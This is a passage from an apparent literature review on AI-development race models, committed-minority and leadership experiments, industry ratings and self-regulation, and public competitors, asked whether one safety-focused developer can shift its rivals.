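With two teams, the careful one has a large effect. Its rival can win two times in three at a safety level of 0.82, so it has no reason to take the risks it took before. With six teams, the careful one almost never wins, and the other five race much as they would without it. Teams in the model don't imitate each other, so the careful team makes its rivals safer only by being easier to beat, which helps little when those rivals must still compete with one another.

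The main assumption here is that a single race settles everything. Teams choose their safety level and can't respond to what the others turn out to do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) relaxes this by having the race run for many rounds and letting developers copy whoever is doing well. Some developers always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Ignoring precautions saves money and multiplies a developer's speed by s, but brings a probability p of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains.

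Suppose careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the prize for finishing first is near, and the sums earned along the way are too small to matter. Count what each of two safe companies earns per round as 1. The companies' earnings are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company earns | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe company earns | 3(1 − p) | 1.5(1 − p) |

Two companies are better off both being safe than both being unsafe if p is above 0.33, but Han and colleagues find that imitation favours safe developers only if p is above 0.78. Between these values, in what they call the dilemma zone, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off with safety. Developers who start safe and then copy their rival do no better than those who are always safe, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they respond.

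That zone contains two different games. If p is below two-thirds, a company does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, denies that today's AI race is one. If p is above two-thirds, each company does best by matching its rival. A tipping point exists only in this second game, and its position follows from the table. In a large population racing in random pairs, safety is the better choice once the share of safe developers passes the following level.

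| Chance of setback for an unsafe developer | Share of safe developers needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | no share is enough |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 18% |

A committed minority of 25% would tip this population toward safety if the chance of a setback were at least 87%, but would have no lasting effect if it were 60%. Safety is harder to sustain with more competitors. With six companies, one careless developer takes the whole prize from five careful ones, so a company among careful rivals has reason to stay careful only if the chance of a setback is above 89%.

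Safe developers do much better when the final prize is far away, because companies then depend on what they earn each round, and customers can refuse a product they discover was built carelessly. Han and colleagues find that safe behaviour usually wins in these conditions, sometimes even when faster innovation would have been better for society. A company that expects decades of ordinary competition should therefore behave differently from one that expects a decisive breakthrough in two years, even if they face the same rivals and rules.

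### Unequal companies

In these models every developer has the same standing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks where developers compete with and copy only their neighbours. The results barely change on a regular grid, where each developer has four neighbours, but unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer on networks where a few developers have very many connections and most have few.

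Cimpeanu and colleagues then place developers who always act safely in the network, starting at the best-connected positions. When the prize is near, putting them at the hubs sharply increases safety among the other developers. When it is distant, one such developer at the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, is enough to make everyone act safely in most runs.

That is about the most encouraging result in this literature for a safety-focused market leader, but it depends on how success is measured in the simulation. A developer's score is its total earnings from all its races, so a hub looks successful to its neighbours partly because it runs more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's score by its number of neighbours, the result is roughly the same as on the regular grid. The simulated populations also have 100 to 1,024 members. Half a dozen frontier developers who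 all compete with and watch one another are much closer to the fully connected case, which has no hubs. The result may apply better to the wider industry of smaller developers and companies that build on frontier models.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that favour cooperation, and the earnings table helps show how they work. Shared upside means a company earns a lot when everyone is careful. Low exposure means it loses little if it is careful and its rival isn't, and low advantage means it gains little by exploiting a careful rival. Shared downside means mutual carelessness is bad for both. High trust means each expects the other to be careful. If the chance of a setback is 70%, for example, a company needs to be at least 82% sure that its rival will be careful for being careful to earn it more than being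 careless.

A safety-focused developer can affect some of these factors more easily than others. It lowers its rivals' exposure by publishing a cheap safety technique, and it may earn their trust by admitting inspectors. It can do little about the advantage of being first, which depends on customers and the technology. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do, which requires very few resources.

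### What rivals do when one company slows down

Several models from 2026 include the possibility of a disaster that harms everyone, and some of them cover how competitors respond to restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the school of two of the economists, a firm that can credibly commit to moving more cautiously should cause its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A policy that the firm can rewrite under pressure would have little effect, because the commitment has to be credible.

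In the same model, however, when there are more than a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though building the AI has negative expected value for the winner. A firm that withdrew would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. In the paper's model, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a limit, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If one company adopts that limit alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and Gan warns that under other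 assumptions about the prize they may not slow down at all.

Those percentages describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. The model is more useful for comparing speed with safety effort. Forcing every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from 5% in the baseline, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. If that is even roughly right, rivals could copy much of Anthropic's safety work and the total risk would still not fall much unless companies also slowed down.

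*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more hopeful about restraint without a rule. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. If racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety knowledge advances at half of racing speed, slowing to match it lowers their annual profit growth by about five percentage points. Both firms prefer this to endless racing when the effective risk of disaster is above about 5% a year.

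Two firms may race even if both prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, while at intermediate risk either outcome can sustain itself. In the pacing outcome, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and a firm that is ahead goes only a certain distance beyond safety, then stops until safety or its rival catches up. Only the leader's capability determines the risk, so a pause by the firm in second place does not reduce the risk at that moment. This gives some support to Amodei's view that a company has more influence at the frontier, although the leader in this model uses its position to stop and lets its rival catch up.

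Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. In the 2013 model, two teams with the values used above face a 50% chance of disaster if they know nothing about capabilities and 67% if they know them, because a team that sees a close rival takes more risk. In the 2026 model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Real companies can too, so the 2026 model is probably the better guide to a long race. Near the finish, when companies have no time left to respond, knowing that a rival is just behind could still be dangerous.

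*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding whether to release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it first. The firm that releases early wins a larger market share. For some parameter values, the only stable outcome is that both release early, and a firm that waited alone would lose market share to the other. For other values, it is stable for both to wait or for both to rush, and each rushes only because it fears the other will. In that case, a believable promise to wait could change the outcome. Choi and colleagues also find cases where firms wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release.

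Competition can also favour safety when customers bear the cost of failures. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses buy access to a provider's model and lose money when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge more for a safer one. More competition among these businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This incentive probably works better for ordinary failures than for catastrophes.

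### Committed minorities in the laboratory

The best-known experimental figure for a tipping point is 25%. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, the experimenters showed pairs of players a picture of a face and paid them if they typed the same name for it. Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates, who made up 15% to 35% of a group depending on the trial, then began using a different name and kept using it. Minorities of about a quarter or more changed the group's choice, while smaller ones failed.

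*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar naming game played by language model agents in groups of 24 to 200. The agents also settled on shared names without central direction, and committed minorities could overturn them. The size of minority required differed widely between models and depended on which name the group already used, so the threshold is not always 25%, even in a game almost identical to Centola's.

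The naming game gives a minority favorable conditions for changing a norm. Players care only about matching their next partner and have no reason to prefer one name over another, so once enough partners use the new name, switching to it immediately earns more money. In a safety race, a company with a careful rival may earn more by being careless. The confederates in the naming game also had no shareholders, so they could keep losing rounds for as long as the experimenters wanted.

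A percentage also means little among six companies. One company is 17% of them and two are 33%, so no minority can be close to 25%. It is unclear whether to count companies, revenue or capability, now that these no longer correspond. Granovetter's approach of identifying which company would move second suits an industry this small much better.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) examines norms that people have reasons to abandon. Participants chose between two options and paid a penalty when they failed to match the people they met. The experimenters changed the payoffs so that more and more participants would gain if everyone switched to the other option. Many groups did not switch. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would switch in 96% of cases. When participants could set the penalty for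 nonconformity themselves, they often set it too high and trapped themselves in the old norm.

Andreoni and colleagues found that the people who started change tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more. Most groups also abandoned the bad norm after interventions that helped everyone understand the benefits of change. This would matter for AI if most developers privately wanted longer testing but each believed that the others didn't. A joint public statement could then do more to change the norm than one company testing longer at its own expense. If some developers do profit from short tests, agreement about the facts won't persuade them to test longer.

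### Leading by example when it costs something

Public goods games come closer to the economics of safety, because each player does better by letting others contribute. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) gave members of four-person groups 20 tokens each. Each token put in the common pot paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. The experimenters asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when others gave more, though usually a little less than the others' average. About 30% gave nothing, regardless of how much the others gave.

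A leader's example can influence the first group but not the second. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by Example with and without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, had one member contribute first and the others contribute after seeing the amount. Contributions rose, and they rose further when the leader could exclude a member from the group. Anthropic can't exclude a competitor from the AI market, although a government or a large enough customer might be able to.

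In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) tested the case most like pollution or catastrophic risk. Players could invest in something that benefited themselves but harmed the group. When a leader set a good example, followers invested 13% less in the harmful option on average. The effect was modest, and the players were not trying to drive one another out of business.

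In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants in a race and asked them to choose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Choosing Unsafe earned more immediately and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but a winner could lose everything, with a probability that grew with the share of Unsafe choices up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and players did not know which round would be the last.

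Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that they responded to their rival's moves. If the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised by about 80% the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. A Safe move by the rival made players more likely to switch to Safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risk, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included.

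These patterns suggest that good and bad conduct can both spread between two competitors. They are associations within the game, because each move also reflects everything that came before it, and Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign any player to always choose Safe. Under the game's payoffs, a rival's best reply to such a player in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% is to choose Unsafe exactly once. This wins the race with only a 10% chance of losing the prize. The committed player would get its rival to choose Safe in eight of the nine rounds but would lose the race, which is close to what happens with two teams in the extended version of the 2013 model.

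In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models. Humans had chosen Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33%, and three Gemini models in 73% to 83%. These figures are not good evidence of how the models' makers behave, or even of how much the models care about safety. Pham and colleagues audited a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Replacing the words for the two moves with arbitrary letters also changed its play in some versions of the game, depending on which letter stood for Safe.

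## Field studies of ratings, disclosure and self-regulation in other industries

Unlike players in a laboratory race, who see each other's moves on a screen, firms in a real industry often learn how a rival behaves only if somebody measures it and publishes the result. Governments and rating agencies have published such measurements of restaurants, hospitals and factories for decades, and researchers have tracked what the firms did next.

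### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Inspectors in Los Angeles County had been scoring restaurants' hygiene for years, but customers had no easy way to see the scores. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and four weeks later the county voted to make restaurants display their results in the window. From January 1998 inspectors issued each restaurant a card showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s and the score itself for anything lower.

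Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. The average hygiene score rose from about 75 to 90, but the county also changed its scoring rules twice during that period. They attribute about 8 points of the rise to the first rule change, 2 to the second, and 4.4 (an improvement of 5.3%) to compulsory grade cards. Comparing the raw averages would therefore overstate the effect of the cards more than threefold.

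Customers responded to the cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant. Most of the improvement in scores came within six months. The main weakness of the design is that every restaurant in the county received a card at its next inspection, so there was no comparison group of restaurants scored over the same months but not given cards.

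The study is best known for a third finding, that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and concluded that this result does not hold up. A huge salmonella outbreak, which investigators traced mainly to one egg ranch, had hit Southern California a few years before the cards, and cases were already falling across the region when the cards were introduced. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, and found an apparent effect of about the same size.

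Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is not significant, and suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it doesn't easily explain why the decline was larger in those counties and began before the cards existed.

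Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so there is still good evidence that restaurants earned better grades and that customers cared about them. The evidence that fewer people fell ill is now poor, but unfortunately this was the finding that influenced policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grading since 2003, and people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

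Scores can also rise without any change in the kitchen. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

How scores are presented also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a later project in which the review site Yelp displayed hygiene scores that San Francisco had already been collecting. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A warning shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and a restaurant that had received one warning became less likely to receive a second.

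### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rate among each hospital's coronary bypass patients, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The two states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see signs of illness that the states' data don't include. Surgeons can therefore lower their published death rates either by operating better or by choosing patients who are healthier than the data suggest.

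Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, separated the two by including patients who did not have surgery. Doctors can decide who gets a bypass but have very little say in who arrives with a heart attack, so the researchers used records of nearly all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year.

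After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 2.4% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere implied, while heart attack patients as a group were no healthier. A heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13%, and all the extra operations went to the healthier patients, who gained no measurable benefit. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and care cost more. The evidence that more of these patients died is weaker, because the increase in deaths was significant under only one of the two start dates that Dranove and colleagues tried for New York.

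Earlier researchers had called New York's report cards a success because deaths among bypass patients fell. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, they found a similar result, with a death rate within a year about one percentage point lower. But the sickest patients fared worse even as the published figure improved. In a survey they cite, 63% of surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

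One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. The study covers at most the first four years, which is too short for bad surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to make slow improvements. When Dranove and colleagues allowed for a separate long-run trend in the two states, the differences in treatment disappeared, but the differences in costs and health outcomes remained.

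Both the improvement and the gaming seem to depend on report cards being public. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012) cites two studies that found providers selecting patients and improving quality when report cards were public, and argues that private ones give them less reason to do either.

Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation, because doctors then have less control over who is counted. A rating of AI developers that covered only released models would have the same flaw as the original report cards, since a developer could keep a worrying model for internal use and still score well.

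### Ratings of pollution and charity

KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency, began rating large companies around 1990 for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) examined how firms' toxic emissions changed when KLD extended its environmental ratings to more companies. Firms that received a poor first rating tended to cut their emissions more than firms with better ratings or none. However, the worst polluters may have had the most room to improve and might have done so even without the ratings.

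Chatterji and Toffel expected the largest response from firms that could improve cheaply, and many firms could. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) gives examples from government records. An electrical equipment maker reduced its copper emissions by lowering the margin of error in its wire cutting from 10% to 7%, and a chemical company sent supervisors round every four hours to look for leaks. It is less clear that a bad rating would persuade a company to do something that seriously hurt its business.

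Sharkey and Bromley themselves ask whether a firm changes when its competitors are rated, which is closer to the race to the top. They followed 252 firms from 2000 to 2004 and compared each firm with itself over time. On average, when the share of a firm's competitors with a rating rose by one percentage point, the firm's emissions were 6.6% lower. At that rate, a ten-point rise would halve the firm's emissions, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

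The average also hides large differences:

| KLD's rating of the firm | Did its emissions fall as KLD rated more of its competitors? |
|---|---|
| Good, mixed or neutral | Yes, in every setting |
| Poor | Only in highly competitive or heavily regulated industries |
| None | Only in heavily regulated industries |

The unrated firms are the best test of whether a standard spreads to companies that nobody is watching, and they cut emissions in response to their competitors' ratings only in industries that were already heavily regulated. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that these firms may expect to be rated next. The findings are associations, and some other industry-wide change could have affected both ratings and emissions, although the result held after they controlled for a general decline in competitors' emissions.

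A good rating can make a firm behave worse. In *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos describe their study of KLD's early ratings of corporate charity. KLD labelled a company generous if it gave away at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profit, and hoped that other companies would try to catch up, but they did not respond. The labelled companies cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profit to about 1.5%.

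Lewis and Carlos rule out the possibility that the generous firms' giving simply returned to normal, because those firms had been giving more for many years before the ratings began. They argue that managers did not want shareholders to see them as generous with shareholders' money. Analysts and institutional investors did later mark down companies with favourable ratings. A safety-focused developer could face the same problem if its investors regard long testing as waste, since a ranking that puts it far ahead of its rivals could lead them to push for cuts to that testing.

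### Silence that nobody punishes

Some cities in Los Angeles County did not at first require restaurants to display their hygiene grade cards. Hygiene scores rose by 3.9% in those cities, compared with 5.3% where display was mandatory. Restaurants in those cities could expect display to become mandatory, so Jin and Leslie do not interpret the 3.9% rise as the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, even though it fits that prediction. By the end of 1998, 80% of the restaurants in their sample were in cities that required display.

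Maricopa County in Arizona offers a cleaner test. Since 2011, its inspectors have asked the manager at the start of each visit whether the restaurant wants a letter grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* reports that many of the best A restaurants declined, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants accepted to stand out. Disclosure theory predicts that the best restaurants will accept and the worst will decline. The proposed explanation is that a restaurant with an excellent reputation can show its confidence by declining a grade. If customers think that way, they can't tell from a missing grade whether a restaurant is excellent or bad.

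In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin studied the same problem in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate, so guessers should have assumed the lowest number when the first player said nothing. Many guessed too high. The first players revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and those who withheld them had judged fairly accurately how gullible the guessers would be.

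Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the silent players had been hiding. Restaurant customers get a little of this feedback, because they sometimes get sick after a bad meal. People who use an AI model almost never find out what its developer left unpublished, and a rare catastrophe would teach them only after causing serious harm. So the public may not develop on its own the suspicion of silence that unravelling requires.

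### Self-regulation with and without sanctions

The American chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India badly damaged its reputation. The industry's trade association required its members to commit to codes on pollution, safety and openness. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members did not reduce their emissions any faster than non-members. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme.

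King and Lenox blame the absence of explicit penalties. A company that joined and did nothing got the same badge as one that spent heavily, so membership was most attractive to firms that needed a better image and cost least for those that ignored the codes. Imitation among respected companies was supposed to prevent this, but it was evidently too weak. Joining Responsible Care would pass the first two of the four checks for influence, since companies adopted the same detailed codes one after another, but it would fail the third because joining cost very little.

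After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a much tougher arrangement, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of inspectors, including staff from other companies' plants, to evaluate every plant in the country. INPO presents its unpublished grades to the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses poor performers in front of the peers whose opinion they value most. The grades can also affect what a plant pays for insurance, and INPO has the backing of a federal regulator that can shut a plant down.

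The operators had an unusual reason to accept this. A serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, so each company had a direct financial interest in the safety of the worst operator. AI developers may be in a similar position, but they compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear utilities of that period had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other.

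It is hard to tell how much INPO achieved, because every American operator belongs to it, which leaves no non-members to compare, and because the government tightened its own rules after the same accident. The case for sanctions therefore rests partly on other evidence. Sharkey and Bromley cite a study of water pollution in which regulators fined a few firms and pollution fell across the state. It fell by much more than the fined firms could account for, evidently because other firms had concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement.

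A regulator can also give companies a financial reason to do well in a comparison without fining them. Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, compares their costs when it sets the prices they may charge, roughly as Shleifer proposed. Yet more than three decades after privatisation, this incentive has not closed the gaps between companies. Ofwat still finds that some cost noticeably more to run than others of similar size, although some of the difference probably reflects geography and old pipes that the comparison captures badly.

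### A scorecard for technology companies

In 2011, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, began publishing a scorecard, "Who Has Your Back". It gave technology companies stars for practices such as requiring a warrant before handing over a user's messages, telling users about government requests for their data, and publishing how many requests they received. Few companies earned many stars in the first edition, but within a few years several large ones had nearly all of them.

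In some respects, this was probably a success for public comparison. EFF published specific criteria for earning each star, and a company could meet most of them by changing a written policy. If a company adopted the wording of a criterion shortly before the next edition, the scorecard is a likely cause.

The timing of the overall rise is much weaker evidence of EFF's influence. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were obtaining from these companies. This alarmed foreign customers and gave every large firm a commercial reason to show that it resisted the government. EFF also revised its criteria between editions, so, as with the Los Angeles hygiene scores, totals from different years do not measure the same thing. To separate the effect of the scorecard from that of the revelations, a researcher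 would need similar companies that EFF never rated but that the revelations hurt just as badly. Without that comparison, we can give the scorecard some credit for the form of the new policies, but not for the whole change.

Companies also earned stars mostly for promises. An outsider could read a company's policy on warrants but could not see how its lawyers responded to a secret order.

### When ratings change conduct

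Whether a rating works as intended depends largely on whether a firm can raise its score more easily in some unintended way. Restaurants could clean their kitchens in a few weeks, and the inspector arrived without warning, so cleaning was often the easiest way to get an A. Surgeons could improve their scores by turning patients away. American law schools, according to research that Sharkey and Bromley describe, first denounced the *U.S. News* rankings and then worked on whatever raised their position, with much less obvious benefits for students. Phillip Leslie himself warned, in an article from Stanford GSB (2005), that health insurers might respond to grades by trying to meet the criteria even where the criteria were the wrong ones for them.

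A rating must also measure the right thing. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's environmental ratings with companies' later pollution and violations. Companies with more "concerns" went on to pollute slightly more and break slightly more rules. KLD's environmental "strengths", which credit companies for good practice, predicted neither pollution nor violations. A company that wanted to look better could therefore collect strengths without becoming any cleaner. Rating AI developers on their announced policies risks the same problem, because a count of policies resembles KLD's strengths more than its concerns.

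For a rating to work, someone also has to act on it, and the firm has to care how that person responds. Diners took their money to better-rated restaurants, and nuclear executives feared the reactions of their peers, their insurers and the regulator. KLD's ratings put no such pressure on the companies it did not call generous, and the companies it did call generous worried about people who might object to their giving. Poorly rated polluters responded only where competition or regulation made a bad reputation damaging.

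AI developers are in some ways closer to the surgeons than to the restaurants, because they know far more about their models than any rater does and often decide which models and tests an outsider sees. An inspector who could arrive unannounced and choose what to examine would remove much of that advantage. But a good example from the best firms was not enough to create such an inspector in any of these industries. It took a television scandal and a law in Los Angeles County, and an accident in the nuclear industry.

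## Field studies of public, non-profit and open-source competitors

Governments can also try to change an industry by competing in it. Chile's mayors tried this with pharmacies after the three largest chains, which held around 80% of the market, were caught colluding in 2008. One mayor opened a public pharmacy in October 2015 and became so popular that dozens of others, from every party, soon did the same. By the end of 2018, 146 of Chile's 344 counties had one. The mayors evidently influenced each other, but that doesn't mean they influenced the private pharmacies.

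### Cheap medicine in Chile, cheap milk in Mexico

Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2023), in *The Economics of the Public Option*, found that the public pharmacies charged on average about 34% of the private price for the same drugs. They are non-profit by law, and most buy through a state body that also bargains for public hospitals. But they are less convenient. Each county has only one, and the average resident has 20 private pharmacies closer to home. Public pharmacies stock 2.2 versions of a typical drug, compared with 15.2 in private pharmacies, and have shorter opening hours and longer waits.

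Atal and colleagues measured how public pharmacies affected private ones by using differences in opening dates, which depended partly on unexpected delays in getting sanitary permits. Simply comparing counties with and without a public pharmacy would have been misleading, because those that opened one were richer and more densely populated. Private pharmacies' prices and sales showed no unusual trend in the 12 months before an opening. Eighteen months after it, private pharmacies in the area were selling about 4% less, their prices were 1% higher, and they stocked the same number of varieties as before.

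The price rise makes sense if the customers who left were mostly the price-sensitive ones. Suppose a private pharmacy pays 2 for a drug and has ten customers, six who will pay up to 6 and four who will pay up to 9. It charges 6, because selling to all ten at that price makes a profit of 40, while selling to only four at 9 would make 28. Then a public pharmacy opens, and five of the six price-sensitive customers switch to it. The private pharmacy would now make only 20 at a price of 6 but still 28 at 9, so it raises its price to 9. If the public pharmacy had been so convenient that nobody would pay a private one more than 5, the private pharmacy would have cut its price to 5.

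Atal and colleagues estimate that a public pharmacy in every county would still cut Chilean consumers' yearly drug spending by 1.6%, or $61.5 million, slightly more than the policy would cost. But the customers who switched to public pharmacies got all of the gain, and those who stayed with private ones paid more.

Mexico's government sells milk through its own shops at about a third of the private price. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira (2022), in *Should the Government Sell You Goods?*, divided the country into hexagons and compared prices in each hexagon before and after a new shop opened. Within two years, private milk was 2.3% cheaper. No private supplier left the market. Sales and prices of soft drinks, yogurt and cereals did not change, so a general fall in local demand is unlikely to explain the lower milk price.

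Private prices fell in Mexico and rose in Chile because far more people in Mexico regarded the public product as a realistic alternative. In both countries the public product was much cheaper and somewhat worse. Mexicans ranked the government's milk last in a blind tasting, and buyers often had to queue early in the morning. Yet it made up 13% of urban milk sales by value, while Chile's public pharmacies reached a market share of about 4%. Even among well-off Mexican households, around one in seven bought some. After a shop opened, the share of households buying government milk rose by 10 percentage points, but the share buying private milk fell by only 3, so private sellers were still serving many people who now had a cheap option nearby.

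Neither study tests this explanation across the two countries, but there is some support for it within each. In Chile, private prices rose more where the public pharmacy offered less variety. In Mexico, Jiménez Hernández's *Market power and in-kind transfers* reports that private prices fell most for the products that most resembled government milk. A competitor seems to put pressure on an incumbent when the incumbent's remaining customers would seriously consider leaving.

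In Uruguay, a popular state-owned pension fund competes with three private funds. *Regulation by Public Options* (Blanchard, Fleitas and González Valdenegro, 2026) models the market to estimate what would happen if a private firm replaced the state fund. Fees would rise by 150% for the state fund's savers and by 8% at the existing private funds. These results are simulated, but they agree with the Mexican result in suggesting that an attractive public competitor restrains the others.

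In the same model, when Blanchard and colleagues give the state fund stronger non-profit motives, private funds lose their most fee-conscious savers and charge the rest more, as in Chile. This leaves low-wage workers in private funds worse off. Uruguay's parliament introduced a legal limit on fees in 2018, set at 1.5 times the lowest fee in the market, which in practice was the state fund's. The limit works better than a more generous state fund because it raises savings for all workers, and most for the lowest paid. So the state fund probably helped other funds' savers more once a law used its fee as a benchmark than it could have by becoming more generous.

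### Non-profit nursing homes and hospitals

These studies are all mainly about prices. A safety-focused developer wants to change its rivals' quality, so a study of American nursing homes is more relevant. Families find it hard to judge a nursing home's care, and residents may be too ill to complain or move. In *Competitive spillovers across non-profit and for-profit nursing homes*, Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found that for-profit homes provide better care where non-profit homes have a larger share of the market.

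This could simply mean that non-profits tend to open in places where all homes are good. Grabowski and Hirth therefore used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the variation in non-profit share caused by a factor (the instrument) that doesn't otherwise affect quality. This is a serious attempt to deal with the problem, though the results are reliable only if the instrument meets that condition.

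They suggest that non-profit status works as a signal. Families that can't judge quality may choose a non-profit because they expect it to have less reason to cut corners. The families still choosing among for-profit homes are then, on average, better at recognising bad care, so a for-profit home that charges high prices for poor care loses more customers. This sorting can have the opposite effect from the one in Chile because the customers who leave for-profit nursing homes are the easiest to deceive, while those who left in Chile were the hardest to overcharge.

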